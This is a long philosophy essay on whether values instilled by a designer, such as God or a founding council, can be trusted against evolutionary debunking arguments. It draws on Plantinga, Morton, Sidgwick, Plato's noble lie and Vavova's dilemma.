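A designer who gave people the means to work out what is good might not have to know the answers. Derek Parfit (2011) suggests something like this when he says that God might have designed human brains so that people reason their way to true answers in mathematics without any causal contact with mathematical facts, and might have given them a similar ability to respond to reasons.

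Cutter separates two ways God might do this for morality. God could plant an intuition, such as the sense that people ought to keep their promises. People would then be right about promises because God was right. Or God could give people the power to grasp basic moral truths directly, as some philosophers think we grasp that two and one make three. God would then only have to provide the power, and people would have their own access to the truth.

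People who receive only a human designer's conclusions will share the designer's mistakes. Those who learn to judge for themselves may notice the mistakes, just as a chess pupil can learn to beat her teacher.

A chess teacher can tell whether her pupil is improving because games end in wins and losses. A lens maker can test a telescope by pointing it at a church tower whose shape he already knows. But a council would have little besides its own moral beliefs to test whether children were getting better at telling good from bad. If it praised children who agreed with it and corrected those who did not, it would be teaching them its own verdicts while claiming to teach them an ability.

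The council might still hit on the right ability by luck. In a case that Cutter uses to make a related point, someone guesses the combination of a vault and reads the secret documents inside. Their beliefs about the documents come from the documents themselves, but they needed extraordinary luck to get in. A council that gave children real moral insight without being able to recognise it would have been just as lucky.

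Checking facts, spotting contradictions and listening to outsiders are easier to test because they are useful in farming and trade, so a council could teach these skills without first settling what is good. They would help the descendants notice some mistakes, but would not give them a starting point if all their values were wrong.

By its own account, the settlement's council had a view of what a good life was and tried to bring such lives about, which is aiming at the good as such. Its records do not suggest that it wanted its descendants to work out the good for themselves. If it had, it would probably not have favoured couples who were inclined to follow its plan.

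### The set clock

Several philosophers have said that a god could secure moral knowledge. Morton collects some of their remarks in *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?*, including Parfit's and Kahane's comment on Reid's trust in natural beliefs. Matthew Bedke (2009) says that only something like a god, rigging both the ethical facts and the causal order, could make people's intuitions fit the facts. Cutter notes that Bedke means this as an objection to one form of moral realism. Kieran Setiya (2012) argues that if God can know the truth in ethics, God could create people with reliable dispositions. He thinks this is the only hope for ethical knowledge if the facts do not depend on us.

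Not all of these remarks defend a religious view. Kahane goes on to say that people can no longer trust their nature as Reid did, and he quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought such trust had no scientific foundation.

Morton complains that none of these writers describes how the reply is supposed to work, so he supplies what he takes to be the natural version. An all-powerful and all-knowing God could set up evolution to produce people with moral knowledge, or could adjust it along the way, and a morally perfect God would want to do so. Whether a morally perfect God would in fact want this is a separate question.

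Crummett and Swenson explain God's role by comparing moral faculties to a clock. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but anyone who trusts it is right only by luck. If a knowledgeable and competent person set the clock, it is no accident that it shows the right time. They think human moral faculties are like the stopped clock if there is nothing beyond the natural world, but can be like the set clock if God exists.

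Comparing the council to someone setting a clock raises the question of what it set the clock by. If a person carefully sets a clock by a watch that is ten minutes slow, the clock will also be ten minutes slow, but still far more useful than a stopped one. If the watch is six hours out, the clock will be badly wrong all day, however kind and careful the person was. The person also needs some skill with clocks, and the clock has to keep running. God would meet all these conditions by being all-knowing and all-powerful, but whether a council meets each one is a separate question of fact.

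### Plantinga's incompetent angel

Alvin Plantinga's theory of knowledge treats the designer's aim and the designer's competence as separate requirements. He uses the word "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. Every organism or machine has what he calls a design plan, which specifies how it works when nothing is wrong with it. He does not assume that anyone drew up the plan, since evolution might have supplied it. Swinburne, in *Plantinga on warrant*, lists the theory's four conditions, which amount to these:

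1. The believer's faculties are working properly when they produce the belief.
2. The surroundings are similar enough to those that the faculties are meant for.
3. The purpose of the relevant part of the design plan is to produce true beliefs.
4. Beliefs produced in this way are very likely to be true.

Plantinga, in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), supports the third condition with cases of useful optimism. A seriously ill woman may be much more confident that she will recover than the evidence allows, because hope improves her chances. Her mind may be working properly, but the purpose of her optimism is survival rather than truth, so even if she recovers, she did not know beforehand that she would.

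The fourth condition deals with designers who mean well and fail. Plantinga imagines a well-meaning but incompetent angel who tries to create beings capable of knowledge, but most of what they believe is absurdly false. He compares the angel to an infant deity in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. One speaker there suggests that such a deity might have made our world as a clumsy first attempt. The angel's creatures meet the first three conditions, since their faculties work as the angel designed them to, in the right surroundings, and the angel wanted them to have true beliefs. They still know very little, and even their occasional true beliefs are not knowledge.

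Plantinga imagines trying to design a refrigerator that keeps food at 33°F, but doing it so badly that the temperature inside varies between 70 and 85. The refrigerator works exactly as designed, but the food spoils. He also describes a child whose confused parents intend to teach only the truth but teach mostly falsehoods, with an occasional truth by accident. On his view the child does not know even those truths, because when people take something on trust, its standing depends on how well supported it was for whoever told them.

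If the council was as confused as these parents, its descendants would not know that cooperation is good, even if it is. A council that cared only about survival would also fail the third condition, even if the resulting values were accurate. So on Plantinga's theory, aiming at a good thing is not enough for knowledge. Aiming at the good as such does better if a council trying to bring about good lives would also want its descendants to have true beliefs about what a good life is.

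The other two conditions also matter to the settlement. Values that suited a few hundred isolated farmers may mislead their descendants in a busy port, even if the council judged its own circumstances perfectly. Shaping can also have side effects, just as the heart, in Plantinga's example, makes a thumping sound that is no part of its purpose. By choosing even-tempered couples, the council may have unintentionally produced people who are slow to object to injustice. The descendants cannot use the council's good intentions to defend values that it never meant them to have.

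Plantinga discusses an objection to the idea that a designer's purpose matters in this way. William Hasker imagines a man called Geoffrey, whom a random mutation has left blind but able to detect magnetic fields with part of his brain. Geoffrey uses this ability to find his way around his neighbourhood easily, and Hasker thinks he knows where he is, even though nobody planned the ability. Plantinga answers that Geoffrey may have acquired a new design plan by chance. If he has not, Plantinga says, he knows where he is only in an extended sense of "knows".

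Hasker seems to have the stronger argument, since Geoffrey finds his way reliably whatever we say about plans. If so, the council's aim matters mainly as evidence. People who try to get something right usually do better than people who don't, so learning that the council aimed at the good should raise the descendants' confidence in its values. How much more confident they should be depends on how much the council knew.

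### How much a good aim adds

Some invented numbers show how the designer's aim and knowledge combine. Take moral questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a stranger. Suppose that:

- the chance that the council was aiming at the good is 0.8;
- if it was, the chance that it had the right answer to a given question is 0.7;
- the chance that its answer reached the descendants unchanged is 0.9;
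- if the council was not aiming at the good, the chance that the descendants have the right answer is 0.5, the same as guessing.

If the council had a good aim, the descendants can be right in two ways. Either the council was right and its answer arrived unchanged, with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, or the council was wrong and its answer got reversed on the way, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The total is 0.66. Allowing for the possibility that the council did not have a good aim, the overall chance that the descendants are right is 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.628.

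The table changes some of the numbers and keeps the last one at 0.5 throughout.

| Case | Good aim | Council right | Answer unchanged | Descendants right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Certain of a good aim | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Good aim and perfect transmission | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Better-informed council | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Council worse than guessing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
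| Worse than guessing, certain of a good aim | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

If the council's aim was good and transmission was perfect, the descendants are exactly as reliable as the council was. Becoming certain of the council's good intentions raises the descendants' chance of being right only from 0.63 to 0.66. Raising the council's reliability by the same amount, from 0.7 to 0.9, raises that chance to 0.76. In this example, the descendants would gain more from learning that the council was wise than from learning that it was sincere.

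The last two rows describe something like Plantinga's angel. When a designer is wrong more often than right, people are worse off if it sincerely tries to pass on what it believes, and here the descendants would have done better with a council that tossed coins.

These results depend on the assumption that a mistake in transmission always turns a yes into a no or the reverse, which is why two errors can cancel out. With questions that have many possible answers, errors would rarely cancel, and guessing would do much worse than 0.5. The figure of 0.5 also depends on the assumption that a council without a good aim is indifferent to the truth. A council that wanted obedience might do worse than chance on questions about authority, but teach the truth about stealing because theft was a nuisance to it.

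The 0.63 is also an average over two possibilities. The council's aim affected all its lessons at once, so the descendants should expect to answer roughly 66 questions in 100 correctly if the aim was good and 50 if it was not.

Finally, the calculation assumes that people keep whatever values they were given. Suppose the descendants start with 63 right answers out of 100. After years of argument, they correct 12 of their mistakes and abandon 4 correct answers. They now have 71 right, one more than the council would have had. So the designer's reliability limits theirs only if they never improve on what they inherited. Whether they can improve depends on how far Street's objection applies to reflection.

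### Where the designer's values came from

The calculation doesn't explain why the council should be right 70 per cent of the time. Its members also had parents, teachers and an evolutionary history. If such origins give the descendants a reason to doubt their own values, they give the same reason to doubt the council's. In answering the question about their own values, the descendants would therefore raise it about the council's.

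Adding more designers would not help. If the council had learned its values from earlier founders, and those founders from others, each step could introduce new mistakes. With the numbers above, answers that start 70 per cent correct are 66 per cent correct after one transmission and about 52 per cent correct after ten, unless somebody corrects them along the way.

The descendants could use Enoch's argument to explain why the council was fairly reliable. But they share its evolutionary history, so they could apply the same argument directly to themselves. The council gives them further reason to trust their values only if it had learned more about the good than they would have learned on their own. If it had not, its good intentions might still reassure them that deliberate shaping had not made their values much worse, but this would not answer Street's doubts about evolved values in general.

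C. S. Lewis thought that some designers would have no values left to pass on. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagines a future in which a few people, whom he calls the conditioners, can use breeding, education and psychology to give later generations whatever conscience they choose. Earlier teachers, he says, handed on a morality they had themselves received, and it bound them as much as their pupils. He compares them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners regard morality as a natural product that they have learned to manufacture.

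Lewis argues that this leaves them with nothing to guide their choice. They know how to produce a dozen different ideas of the good and have to decide which. They cannot appeal to the good, because what people will mean by "good" is one of the things they are deciding. They cannot appeal to a duty to humanity either, because they must also decide whether the sense of duty should continue. Lewis expects them to fall back on whatever impulses they happen to have. He does not suppose they start out as bad people, and some of their impulses may be kind. But they would have no reason to prefer the kind ones, so later generations could only hope that kindness happened to be the strongest.

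If Lewis is right about the conditioners, they cannot aim at the good as such, since they no longer believe there is anything to get right. They might still aim at something that is in fact good, such as health, but they would have picked it for no good reason.

Lewis's argument is less convincing when applied to everyone who understands how to instil values. A psychologist may know exactly how children come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and how to train them to enjoy it, while remaining sure that it is wrong. She can use that conviction to decide what to teach. Lewis's conditioners are in difficulty because they no longer trust any of their moral convictions, and knowing how to produce a conviction does not force anyone into that position. The settlement's council wrote that it wanted later generations to live good lives, so it apparently still had moral convictions. It could use them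 to choose what to teach, although they might have been mistaken.

Crummett and Swenson address the regress, since they use God's moral knowledge to explain ours and then ask how God came to have it. Some theists answer that moral facts depend on God's will, desires or character. Crummett and Swenson worry that this makes morality arbitrary, because if keeping promises is right because God wants people to keep them, its rightness cannot be God's reason for wanting this.

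Cutter suggests that God's commands could create some duties without all of morality depending on God's will. On this view, torturing innocent people would be wrong whatever God commanded, and so would disobeying a legitimate authority without good reason. Because of that general duty to obey, God could create further duties through commands, including commands conveyed by dispositions built into human nature. Similarly, if a legitimate council taught everyone to drive carts on the left, people would have a duty to do so, even if the council had no moral insight into which side was better. But the council could not make contentment good in the same way, and the descendants are also questioning its right to be obeyed.

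Crummett and Swenson prefer an answer based on God's nature. They suggest that Bob, a human being, could not become a tree. You might destroy Bob and end up with a tree, but the tree would not be Bob, because being a tree is incompatible with what he is. Likewise, they say, God is by nature a being that believes all truths, so God could not exist without moral knowledge.

An atheist may reply that it is extremely implausible that anything has such a nature. Crummett and Swenson answer that theism is a simple hypothesis, because all of God's essential attributes follow from a single one, such as perfection. But even if such a being is possible, their answer implies only that God would have true moral beliefs. It doesn't explain how God comes to have them. Cutter proposes that God directly perceives moral truths, which would at least connect those truths to God's beliefs.

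The settlement's council cannot use this answer, because nothing in its members' nature prevented them from being wrong about the good. The descendants would need some reason to think the council understood the good better than they do before relying on its judgement.

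## Whether a good designer would instil true values or only useful ones

A designer could understand the good perfectly and still decide not to teach it. The benevolent-designer reply relies on the assumption that a designer who aims at the good would give people true beliefs about what is valuable. But a kind designer might care more about other things. A father tells a frightened child that there is nothing outside the window before he has looked, because the child needs sleep more than the truth. A designer might likewise want people to be happy or peaceful, and give them whichever beliefs had that effect.

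If happiness and peace sometimes matter more than knowing the truth about morality, a designer who aims at whatever is good will sometimes prefer to instil false values.

### Plato's noble lie

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a founding myth for an ideal city, which translators often call the noble lie. The citizens will hear that they were formed inside the earth, so the land is their mother and they are all siblings. They will also hear that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates thinks the story would make people care more for the city and for one another. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks later ones might. Socrates also wants the rulers to decide which couples have children and to hide this behind a rigged lottery, so that disappointed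 citizens will blame their luck.

A defender of Plato can say that citizens who believe the myth are wrong about where they came from but may be right that they owe one another loyalty. A designer could therefore lie about the facts in order to instil true values. This is a fair defence of the part of the myth about brothers and sisters. The part about metals is harder to defend, because it teaches people that they should accept the class their rulers put them in, and the myth would support that lesson just as well if the rulers had sorted people badly.

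Plato did not think a god would lie in this way. Socrates says that people find falsehoods useful when they do not know what happened long ago, when they fear their enemies, or when a friend has gone mad and needs restraining. A god has none of these reasons to lie, but a founding council might have all of them.

### Sidgwick's secret morality

Sidgwick considered hiding part of morality itself, whereas Plato's rulers mostly deceive people about facts. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *Methods of Ethics* he observes that a community may need people to generally keep a rule, even though a certain number of breaches would do more good than harm. He compares this to a doctor who recommends occasionally departing from a diet. If everyone knew about the exceptions, too many people would claim them. Sidgwick concludes that it may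 be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He adds that this conclusion should also stay secret, and that it may be best if ordinary morality keeps rejecting it.

An invented example shows why a designer might agree. Suppose people are tempted to break 100 promises, and should break 5 of them. If they believe that nobody may ever break a promise, they keep all 100 and so act wrongly 5 times. If they know that there are exceptions, they break those 5 but also talk themselves into breaking 15 others, and so act wrongly 15 times. A designer who cared only about right conduct would teach people never to break a promise, even though that rule is false.

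Bernard Williams condemned this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its enlightened few to colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, note that it also conflicts with the views of Kant, John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and others. Such critics commonly think that moral principles must be ones that people could openly accept together. A designer who agreed would not teach one morality and follow another. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer side with Sidgwick, because if results make acts right, some acts will be right only while they stay secret. So whether a good designer would teach the true morality depends partly on which morality is true, and people who doubt their instilled values are in a poor position to judge that.

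Another reply does not require choosing between moral theories. The false rule does better in the example only because people make excuses for themselves. A designer who could shape character might rid them of this habit and then tell them the truth. God could presumably do this, but a council that could only arrange marriages and give lessons might find the false rule much easier to teach.

### Could a good God deceive people?

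Descartes argued that people can trust their clearest perceptions because God is no deceiver. Hobbes objected that nobody blames doctors who deceive patients for their health or parents who deceive children for their own good. Descartes answered that it is contradictory to suppose that God intends to deceive. Wielenberg (2010) calls this reply disappointing in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*.

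Wielenberg raises the worry again through the problem of evil. William Rowe asked readers to imagine a fawn trapped in a forest fire. Nobody can see what would justify God in permitting its suffering, and Rowe took the many cases like this as evidence that God does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about possible goods and evils to conclude that no justification exists. Wielenberg points out that people must then also know too little to conclude that God has no justification for lying to them. If so, nobody can know anything solely because God has said it.

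Aaron Segal replied in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the one sceptical theists use. People might trust God without first surveying every reason God might have for lying. They might do so, for instance, because God's earlier statements have turned out to be true, or because lying is wrong and God is perfect.

Law (2014), in *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, defends Wielenberg with the case of Sally, who draws a ball from an urn and lies to you if it is black. You have no idea how many of the balls are black. People usually tell the truth, but once you know about the urn, that is no longer a reason to believe her. A good record may not help, since confidence tricksters begin by telling the truth. Law argues that God's perfection makes the problem worse, because a morally perfect being is certain to act on any reason that makes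 lying the right thing to do.

Hudson (2014), in *The Father of Lies?*, questions the view that God never lies, whatever the reason. He finds it odd for morality to permit killing to save innocent lives but forbid lying to save them. He also notes that a ban on lying would not rule out other kinds of deception. This matters for instilled values because someone who breeds and trains people to find a thing good can mislead them without saying anything false.

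In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* (2025), Wielenberg changes his diagnosis. He accepts that sceptical theism is too modest a view to cause the problem. He now argues that the problem arises because people understand very little of why God acts and the Bible shows God deceiving people about the future. In one of his examples, Jesus tells his disciples that their own generation will see the end of the age, though many Christians read that passage differently. Wielenberg compares God to a waiter. A customer can normally assume that her coffee is safe, but not if the waiter has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons she cannot understand.

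The diagnosis needs both the claim that God has deceived people and the claim that they don't understand God's reasons. Wielenberg allows that if God had never deceived anyone, people could perhaps infer that God is reliable even without understanding those reasons. The believer's best course is therefore to dispute that God has deceived anyone, which seems more promising than arguing that a good being could never deceive. But a record of honesty is informative only where people could check what they were told, and checking moral beliefs would require already knowing some moral truths.

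### Morton's challenge to the natural reply

These arguments show that a good God might have reasons to leave people with false values. Morton asks what reason God would have to give them true ones. The natural reply, as he calls it, is that God steers evolution towards moral knowledge because a morally perfect being wants its creatures to be good, and people cannot be good without it. *Might God Help Explain Moral Knowledge?* (2023) also appeals to divinely guided evolution.

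Sidgwick's argument casts doubt on the claim that goodness needs moral knowledge, since the people in the promising example behave better without it. Someone might answer that a good person must understand why acts are right, not just do them. But that is a dispute about what goodness is, which is where Morton's objection starts. Both premises of the natural reply are substantive moral claims, and the debunker has just argued that nobody knows any such claim to be true. Morton compares this to urging a friend to give up meat because it harms animals, while admitting that you don't know whether it does. The same problem arises if the reply says that God wants people to have moral knowledge because it will help them maximise happiness, since this still assumes that a perfect being would want happiness maximised.

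Morton turns this into a rule he calls No Moral Claims, under which a reply to the debunker may not rely on a substantive moral premise. Philosophers disagree about the rule. Morton assumes it for the sake of argument, partly because without it anyone could use Enoch's reply, and belief in God would give no special advantage.

### What a reply relies on and what merely enables it

In Morton's sense, a reply relies on a claim when the claim is part of the explanation of why people have moral knowledge. Some things are not part of the explanation but must be true for it to work. For example, Morton's desire for a Dr Pepper explains why he walked to the shop. He would have stayed at home if he had had a stronger desire to do so, but the absence of that desire only enables the explanation. If an explanation had to include the absence of everything that would have prevented the outcome, it would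 never end.

The rule forbids relying on moral claims but permits moral enabling conditions. Morton argues that it must permit them, because every account of moral knowledge requires that no evil demon is deceiving us about everything, and "evil" is a moral word. A rule that excluded such conditions would defeat every possible reply, religious or not.

Morton then needs to show that God acted to give people moral knowledge. He argues that a perfect being always does what it has most reason to do, because it knows its reasons, its motives match them, and it never suffers from weakness of will. So a believer has to show that God had a reason to give people moral knowledge and that no stronger reason counted against it. Morton treats the absence of a stronger reason as an enabling condition, and finds it plausible that it holds.

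The noble lie, Sidgwick's secret morality and Wielenberg's argument all bear on that condition, because each describes a reason that might outweigh the case for telling people the truth. Calling the absence of such reasons an enabling condition means a believer can assume it without breaking the rule, but doesn't give anyone grounds for thinking the assumption is true.

### Morton's two solutions

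Morton next argues that the rule is too broad. Debunkers attack knowledge of moral truths that hold independently of anyone's attitudes, but realists can accept that other truths depend on attitudes, like the one about bringing vanilla ice cream to Schechter's friends. Morton therefore narrows the rule to forbid only moral premises that would be true independently of anyone's attitudes. One of God's attitudes might then supply the reason, provided God does not hold it because of some independent moral truth. Otherwise, the argument would still depend on a forbidden premise.

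In Morton's first solution, God loves people and therefore wants what is good for them, and Morton thinks the explanation can reasonably stop there. Moral knowledge makes people more like God, which is good for them. They come to know what God knows, and they become more likely to do what they have moral reason to do, as God always does.

These steps mention morality, but Morton denies that they are substantive moral claims. He counts a claim as substantive only if its truth would vary with what we have moral reason to do. God would know the moral truth whether morality demanded honesty or deceit, so "God knows the moral truth" is not substantive. The claim that resembling God is good for people needs a different defence. Morton suggests that it makes them happier or satisfies more of their desires, and that these benefits depend on their attitudes.

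That defence makes a noble lie possible again. If God wants people to know the moral truth because it will make them happy, and some comforting falsehood would make them happier, then love gives God a reason to choose the falsehood. Morton could reply that nothing makes people as happy as resembling God does, and many religious people believe this. But the argument then depends on a large claim about happiness.

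In the second solution, God desires to be glorified and has no further reason for this desire. Moral knowledge makes creatures resemble God, and creatures who resemble God glorify God, so God has a reason to provide that knowledge. This version does not depend on what makes people happy. Morton admits that it has its own weakness, since God might desire glory only because glory is good. The explanation would then rest on an independent truth about value.

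Neither solution follows from the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being alone. Jeffrey, in *God and Morality*, finds that arguments in this area often need fuller assumptions about what God is like. Martin Jakobsen reaches a similar view in *A Moral Fine-Tuning Argument* (2023). He says the idea of a creator gives no reason by itself to expect reliable moral beliefs, so he adds the Christian teachings that God made people in God's likeness, for a relationship with God, and able to answer God's call. He expects the resulting moral sense to be fairly reliable but imperfect, because people need some moral judgement to recognise a good example but would not need the example if their judgement were flawless.

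### Designers who do not know every moral truth

Morton's first solution depends on God knowing every moral truth, because otherwise learning a moral truth would not always make people more like God. Descendants become more like a council by sharing its opinions, so if the council wrongly believed that contentment was the highest virtue, a descendant who learned the truth would resemble it less. A loving council that wanted its descendants to resemble it would therefore have a reason to pass on its mistakes.

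The descendants could leave out resemblance and say that the council loved them and wanted them to know what is good. Morton's rule permits this claim because it is only about what the council felt and wanted. But wanting people to know what is good does not give them that knowledge, so the descendants must add that the council was mostly right about the good. Morton's rule forbids this addition because its truth depends on what the moral truths are. If morality had been different, God's beliefs would have been different too, but the council's would have stayed the same.

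A human desire for glory gives even less reason to expect that the instilled values would be true. A council that wanted later generations to honour it would benefit from teaching them deference, whether or not deference was a virtue. If it taught them to judge for themselves, they might not admire it.

### Contentment and deference in the settlement

The settlement's council wrote that it wanted later generations to live good lives, but it could have meant this and still taught them things it did not believe. Suppose its members expected poor soil and long winters. People who want more than such land can give them will be unhappy, so a kindly council might teach that good people are content with what they have. This would spare the descendants a lot of frustration, but a woman whose neighbours cheat her out of her grain would also be taught that her resentment is a fault. The council need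 not have believed that itself, since it may have decided that a calmer community was worth a few unanswered wrongs.

Deference could have a similar history. A tolerable plan that everyone follows may feed more people than an excellent one that half of them ignore. A council that saw this might teach children that following the plan is good in itself, even though its members thought the plan worth following only while it worked. Their descendants would then stay loyal to the plan in conditions where the council would have abandoned it.

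In either case, however wise the council was, its descendants would not have inherited its reliability, because they would not have inherited its beliefs. The council may also have exaggerated the value of cooperation, for equally kind reasons, but people who cooperate can still complain that a joint project is failing. Contented and deferential people are slower to complain, so the descendants are less likely to notice if the council overstated the value of contentment and deference.

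## Whether the reply may assume anything about what is good

A descendant who wants to show that the council taught the truth will soon have to say something about what is good. She might argue that the council understood the good because it taught people to cooperate, and cooperation is good. But the belief that cooperation is good is one of those in doubt. Enoch faces a similar problem when he assumes that survival is somewhat good, as do Skarsaune with pleasure and Brosnan with well-being.

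An argument begs the question when it assumes something it needed to establish. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, reports that Street calls assumptions about what is good "trivially question-begging", because they presuppose the judgements that the evolutionary story puts in doubt. Vavova has made the same complaint about Enoch. Benjamin Fraser (2014), whom Moon quotes in *Debunking Morality*, adds that it does not help to point out how obvious the assumptions seem. If the debunkers are right about what morality is for, people would hold their moral intuitions firmly whether or not they were true. For the same reason, the descendants' certainty does not help them.

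Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, gives an example of a defence that plainly fails. Alex's colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee, and that half of those who take it hallucinate geese for a day or two. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He reasons that someone hallucinating would only imagine geese, whereas he is actually seeing them, so he must not be hallucinating. This is a bad argument even if the drug had no effect and the geese are real.

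Without some restriction on what the reply may assume, people could also use their own moral beliefs to confirm that those beliefs are all true. Someone could consult her intuitions, find that feeding children is good, notice that she believes this, and conclude that her belief is correct. After doing the same for her other moral beliefs, she could conclude that she had been miraculously lucky. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, describe this reasoning and find it more bold than plausible, but they also think the charge of begging the question fails.

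### Three versions of the charge

Korman and Locke look for a general rule that would prohibit replies like Enoch's. They consider three, and argue that each would undermine far more than moral beliefs.

A rule that nobody may use a claim as evidence once an opponent has challenged it would be too strict. Enoch does break this rule, but people can challenge anything, so one conversation with a determined sceptic would leave a person with no justified beliefs. The rule would also stop anyone from using the archive as evidence against the settlement's values, since a child could make the old records unusable by asking why anyone should believe them.

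A rule that nobody may rely on a source of information without independent evidence that it is reliable leads to a regress, because that evidence must come from some source, which would need evidence of its own. People can test their eyes against their ears, but they cannot test all their senses without using at least one of them. Korman and Locke conclude that people have a default entitlement to trust certain sources until they get a reason not to. Perception, memory, introspection and other people's testimony are plausible examples, and Korman and Locke see no good reason to leave out moral judgement.

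Parfit makes a similar point with a story that Katzke quotes in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*. A whimsical despot demands proof that a clock is right, but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could meet this demand, but that would not show that the clock was wrong.

The remaining rule forbids circular reasoning, which here means using a set of beliefs to argue that those same beliefs are reliable. People often have to reason this way. For example, you have to do some mathematics to check whether you are good at it. Debunkers also reason this way when they say that evolution gave people trustworthy eyesight, because the evidence for evolution consists largely of things that biologists have seen.

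These are good objections to the three rules, but a debunker can rely on a narrower one. A default entitlement is a permission that evidence can take away. Alex did not need to test his eyes every morning before trusting them, but he lost his entitlement to trust them about geese when his colleague confessed. Koon defends an independence requirement that fits this case. When evidence casts doubt on a faculty, a person has to set aside the beliefs that faculty gives her while she works out how to respond.

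Under Koon's principle, a belief loses its justification only if the independent evidence suggests, on balance, that its source is unreliable, so this requirement does not demand proof of reliability in advance. He thinks there is no such evidence against eyesight, because by the best available accounts it evolved to represent the surroundings accurately. Korman and Locke also accept that third-factor replies rely on beliefs we are no longer entitled to by default, but they attribute that loss to a missing explanatory link.

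Koon calls the independence requirement the least secure part of his argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that people should weigh all their evidence together, including impressions from the faculty whose reliability is in question. On this view, the descendants could give some weight to their impression that cooperation is plainly good. But Koon points out that evidence of unreliability would still often outweigh such impressions, so rejecting the requirement would help the descendants but would not settle the matter in their favour.

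### Whom the argument is meant to convince

In his 2019 paper, Copp argues that whether an argument begs the question depends on the context in which someone offers it. He holds that replies like Enoch's, and his own quasi-tracking reply, do not beg the question in every context. The hardest audience is someone already convinced that the debunking argument is sound.

Whether the reply may assume that a value is good depends on what the listener doubts. One resident of the settlement is sure that cooperation is good but wonders whether the council knew what it was doing, so a neighbour trying to reassure him can fairly start from the premise that cooperation is good. Another resident thinks the archive has discredited all three of the council's values. The same argument does not help her, because she does not accept that premise.

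This seems right about arguments between people but less helpful to someone thinking alone. A descendant who still feels sure that cooperation is good can start from that belief without begging the question against herself, but she wants to know whether she ought to feel sure.

In 2019, Morton argued that many realists beg the question when they rely on substantive moral claims, but that naturalist realists like Copp do not. He also tries to let people rely on perception and induction when they answer similar arguments about those.

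As Moon notes, Copp thinks he avoids the charge because his society-centred theory rests on philosophical reflection about what morality is and does not depend on moral intuitions. On his view, a Martian philosopher with different intuitions could accept the theory for the same reasons. Moon doubts this. A Martian whose moral intuitions were all about solitary acts of honour would probably not agree that morality exists to meet a society's needs. The settlement's descendants might find Copp's theory very natural, but their lessons taught them to prize a calm and cooperative community, so their agreement would do little to test it.

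### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, leaves it open whether realists may rely on moral claims. She argues that the debunking argument fails either way. On her reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution influenced people's moral beliefs.
2. Evolution favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not it is morally true.
3. The true moral beliefs and the advantageous ones come apart.
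4. So a process that is bad at leading people to the truth influenced their moral beliefs.
5. Beliefs that such a process has influenced are likely to be mistaken.
6. So people's moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

The argument includes step 3 because an influence can reliably produce true beliefs without selecting them for being true. Evolution did not favour true beliefs about cliffs and tigers for their own sake either, but such beliefs keep people alive, so nobody tries to debunk them.

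If people may make moral assumptions when they answer the debunker, they can say that pain is bad and survival is good, and point out that evolution inclined them to believe both. Those beliefs would be safe, and people could use them to correct their other moral beliefs. The debunker would have given them a reason to check their moral views, but not to abandon them all.

If moral assumptions are not allowed, Vavova argues, nobody can accept step 3. Her earlier paper gives an example of why people find that step plausible. They think it is wrong to discriminate by race, although wariness of people who look different may once have been an advantage. But "discrimination is wrong" is a moral belief. Someone who has set aside all such beliefs has no idea what morality requires, so for all she knows it requires exactly what evolution favoured.

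Vavova compares this to asking how likely it is that two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing. The question has no sensible answer if the person asking refuses to say anything about what is inside. A debunker who forbids all moral assumptions has closed the box containing the moral truths, and so cannot claim that its contents differ from those of the other box.

Vavova says this would not show that people's moral beliefs are true. But on her view a debunker has to supply evidence of error, as the optometrist does by finding signs of colour blindness.

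Being allowed to make moral assumptions may also help less than it seems to. If the descendants may assume that cooperation is good, they know that the council was right about one of its three values, but they learn little from this about whether it was right about deference.

Vavova's earlier paper also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the more a debunking argument tries to undermine, the weaker it is likely to be. A descendant who doubts only deference can judge it by everything else she cares about, and may find strong evidence against it. If she doubts all her values, she has nothing left to judge them by. Vavova finds the same pattern in disagreements, where it is more unsettling to disagree about abortion with someone who shares your other moral views than with a psychopath who shares none.

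The comparison is less convincing when someone has deliberately shaped the beliefs. According to the rule of thumb, a council that instilled every value its descendants have would give them less evidence of error than a council that instilled only one, but most people would surely find the first council more worrying.

### Whether an origin can cast doubt by itself

Katzke suggests a way for debunkers to escape the dilemma. They want to show that realism undermines itself, so only realists need to believe that moral truth and evolutionary advantage diverge. But realists believe this because of their other moral views, and if they may keep those views, they can use them to correct their mistakes. Katzke's suggestion therefore works only if something else prevents realists from relying on their moral views.

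In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) goes further and rejects the principle behind Vavova's argument, which is that nobody can discover that she is unreliable about a subject without knowing or assuming something about that subject. Koon imagines a child, Madeleine, who hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on a science-fiction programme. She asks her father, an expert, whether she would be a good judge of where these fields are, and he says no. Madeleine still has no idea what the fields are, but she now has a good reason not to trust her judgement about them.

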